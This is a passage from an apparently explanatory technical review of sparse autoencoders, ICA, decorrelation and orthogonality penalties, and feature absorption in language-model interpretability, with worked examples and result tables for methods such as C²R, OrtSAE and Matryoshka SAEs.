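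The penalty improves editing but probably also discourages shared concepts. Oskin gives the example of a royalty unit that helps represent both kings and queens. This unit is active whenever either is present, so it correlates with the units for both, and the penalty discourages it just as it discourages an "animal" unit next to a "dog" unit. Shared concepts may help a model handle new combinations, but Oskin did not test this. All the results come from a single random seed.

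### Why more units than dimensions matters

These experiments keep the number of neurons fixed, so they cannot give every concept its own neuron if there are more concepts than neurons. A sparse autoencoder can. It takes the activations x of one layer and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

where E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and f usually has many more units than x has dimensions. Column j of D is the *decoder direction* of unit j, the pattern that the unit adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while limiting activity, either by penalizing the sum of the activations or by keeping only the largest ones.

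The toy model's pentagon, which represents five concepts in two dimensions, shows why the extra units matter. A linear unit responds to every concept whose direction is not perpendicular to its own. At most one of the pentagon's directions can be perpendicular to a unit's direction, so every linear unit responds to at least four of the five concepts. Ordinary independent component analysis (ICA) finds at most as many linear units as there are dimensions, so it would find two here, each responding to at least four concepts.

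Adding linear units doesn't help. The correlation matrix of n linear functions of m inputs has rank at most m, so the squared correlations between different units add up to at least n(n − m)/m, or 7.5 for five units in two dimensions. The same bound applies to overlaps between concept directions. The ReLU makes separate units possible. A suitable negative bias cancels the overlap between neighbouring directions, as in the toy model's readout, so each of five ReLU units can respond to a single concept. This works only while concepts rarely occur together, so the method needs sparse concepts.

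Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study this requirement for concepts that occur independently. They prove that an SAE with at least as many units as concepts can recover them perfectly when the concepts are extremely sparse and their directions have no positive overlaps. Having enough units is necessary but not sufficient, as they show that recovery can fail when the other conditions aren't met. Suppose one dimension stores concept a and another stores b − c. If a, b and c have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error can return 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes a look like the strongest concept and c look absent.

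In an early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAEs with ICA using *automated interpretability*. A language model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a description of the unit. A model then uses the description to predict the unit's activity on other texts, and better predictions give a higher score. SAE units scored higher than directions from ICA. The comparison doesn't show whether the higher scores came from the number of units or the pressure towards sparsity, because SAEs differ from ICA in both.

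ICA may also have lacked the years of engineering that SAEs have received. *ICA Lens* (2026) notes that researchers have developed many SAE designs and standard evaluations, while ICA had no stable recipe for fitting language-model activations. The paper provides a more stable fitting procedure, a platform for annotating the components and a broader set of evaluations. This may make ICA useful for a first look at a model with little compute, but ordinary ICA still cannot find more components than the layer has dimensions.

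### A sparse autoencoder that relies on decorrelation

An SAE normally has no independence penalty. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, replaces the decoder and the sparsity penalty with variance and decorrelation terms. The network has one layer, which computes dⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), and training minimizes

−log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ) − Σⱼ log Var(dⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ρᵢⱼ².

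Oursland interprets dⱼ as the distance between the input and a prototype, so a low value means a good match. The first term is small if at least one prototype is close to the input. The second term stops units from becoming constant, and the third penalizes correlations between them.

The experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST and 64 units. Oursland trained the network with different parts of the loss and counted *dead* units, those with almost no variance.

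| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Sum of squared correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 64 | – |
| Prototype and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| All three | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation | 0 | 28 |

Training with the decorrelation term reduced the sum of squared correlations 64-fold, but that sum is the term itself, so the table mainly shows that training can minimize it. Across the 4,032 off-diagonal correlations among the 64 units, the root mean square was 0.68 without the term and 0.08 with it. Oursland calls the units "nearly identical" without the term, but a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of one unit's variance unexplained by the other.

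A linear classifier using the units identified 93.4% of digits correctly, compared with 90.3% using a standard SAE with the same number of units and about 92% using the raw pixels. Oursland had not tuned the SAE's sparsity penalty, and about half of its units were active on each image. As with the self-supervised networks, a linear classifier's accuracy does not show what any single unit represents. Oursland reports no accuracy for a network without the decorrelation term, so it is unclear whether that term helped.

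The incoming weights of the decoder-free units do look like digits, whereas those of the SAE mostly look like noise. The theory suggests a sparse code in which a few prototypes match each image, but the units don't quite produce one. Zero is supposed to mean a strong match, and on an average image 47 of the 64 units were at zero and 17 were active. The test also used fewer units than the images have pixels (784), and Oursland did not try activations from a language model, so the test provides no evidence about superposition.

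### Feature absorption

A more common approach keeps the decoder and discourages its directions from overlapping. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes the cosine similarity between decoder directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes their squared dot products, to let people change one concept without disturbing others. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes overlap between one unit's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, and reports far fewer units that never activate.

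These directions cannot all be perpendicular when there are more units than dimensions, but they can come close. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound on overlaps allows a typical cosine as low as 0.02. An *orthogonality* penalty of this kind compares the patterns that units write, whereas a decorrelation penalty compares when the units are active. The two penalties can work against each other in an SAE, as happens with feature absorption.

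*Feature absorption* occurs when a general unit stops responding to cases for which a more specific unit exists. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give the example of a unit that responds to words starting with S but not to "short", because a unit for that word responds instead. They distinguish this from *feature splitting*, in which one concept is split across several units, such as units for algebra and geometry instead of one for mathematics.

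Sparsity encourages absorption. In the earlier example, 8 of 100 inputs contain an animal other than a dog and 2 contain a dog. Suppose that the language model represents "animal" with one direction and whatever is specific to dogs with a perpendicular one, each with length 1. An SAE with exact units activates both units on a dog, each at 1. If the dog unit's direction instead lies halfway between the two, that unit alone reconstructs a dog exactly, with an activation of √2, and the animal unit can stay inactive.

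| Over 100 inputs | Exact units | Absorbed units |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 12 | 10.8 |
| Correlation between the units | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Both codes reconstruct every input. The sparsity penalty is lower for the absorbed units, and a decorrelation penalty on the SAE's activations would be too. An orthogonality penalty is lower for the exact units, because absorption makes the units' directions overlap. Someone who wants a plain "animal" unit should therefore make the directions orthogonal without penalizing correlated activations.

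Jin and colleagues' method adds a penalty that takes the square root of each unit's summed squared activations over a batch, then adds the results across units. The exact units give √10 + √2 = 4.58, and the absorbed ones give √8 + √4 = 4.83, so this penalty favours the exact units over full absorption, unlike the plain sum of activations. But partial absorption can give an even lower total. If the animal unit falls only to two thirds of its usual activation on dogs and the dog unit makes up the difference, the total is 4.47.

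C²R avoids this problem by multiplying the total by the squared cosine between the two decoder directions, or by zero if the cosine is negative. Exact units have perpendicular directions, so their penalty is zero. The method penalizes each unit only with the unit whose direction is most similar, because penalizing every pair would push unrelated concepts to merge. To save computation, it searches for that neighbour within random blocks of 8,192 units and computes the penalty only at every fifth training step. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers the total without this weighting, and it holds only if the general concept dominates the specific one in a particular way. This condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked.

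### Measuring absorption in language models

To test for absorption, researchers need concepts with known answers. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses the first letters of words and finds more absorption in wider or sparser SAEs. Jin and colleagues used the same kind of test on SAEs with 65,536 units, trained on the middle layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Their baseline, Batch TopK, keeps only the largest activations in each batch. *Matryoshka* SAEs also require smaller subsets of the units to reconstruct the activations, which encourages separate units for general concepts. The table gives averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption.

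| Method | Absorption | Largest cosine with another unit, on average | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.931 |

Making the directions more orthogonal reduced absorption by more than half, as the animal example suggests. The difference between OrtSAE and C²R is smaller than the uncertainty. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption even though their directions overlapped more, so absorption can also be reduced without making the directions more orthogonal. These SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less well, so Jin and colleagues prefer C²R. On Llama-3-8B, C²R lowered absorption from 0.147 to 0.041, again close to the Matryoshka score of 0.035.

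The interpretability scores barely changed, although one method had five times as much absorption as another. The test measures whether a short description predicts a unit's activity, and a description can usually be right even if the unit has a few exceptions. Even a poor SAE can score high. When Jin and colleagues removed the cosine weighting from C²R, the interpretability score rose to 0.987, the highest in that experiment, but the reconstruction became much less faithful to the original model.

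Tests that intervene on units did separate the methods. In one, researchers switch off the units associated with a misleading clue and check whether a classifier stops relying on it. Batch TopK scored 0.035, OrtSAE 0.086, C²R 0.105 and Matryoshka 0.117, the same order as for absorption.
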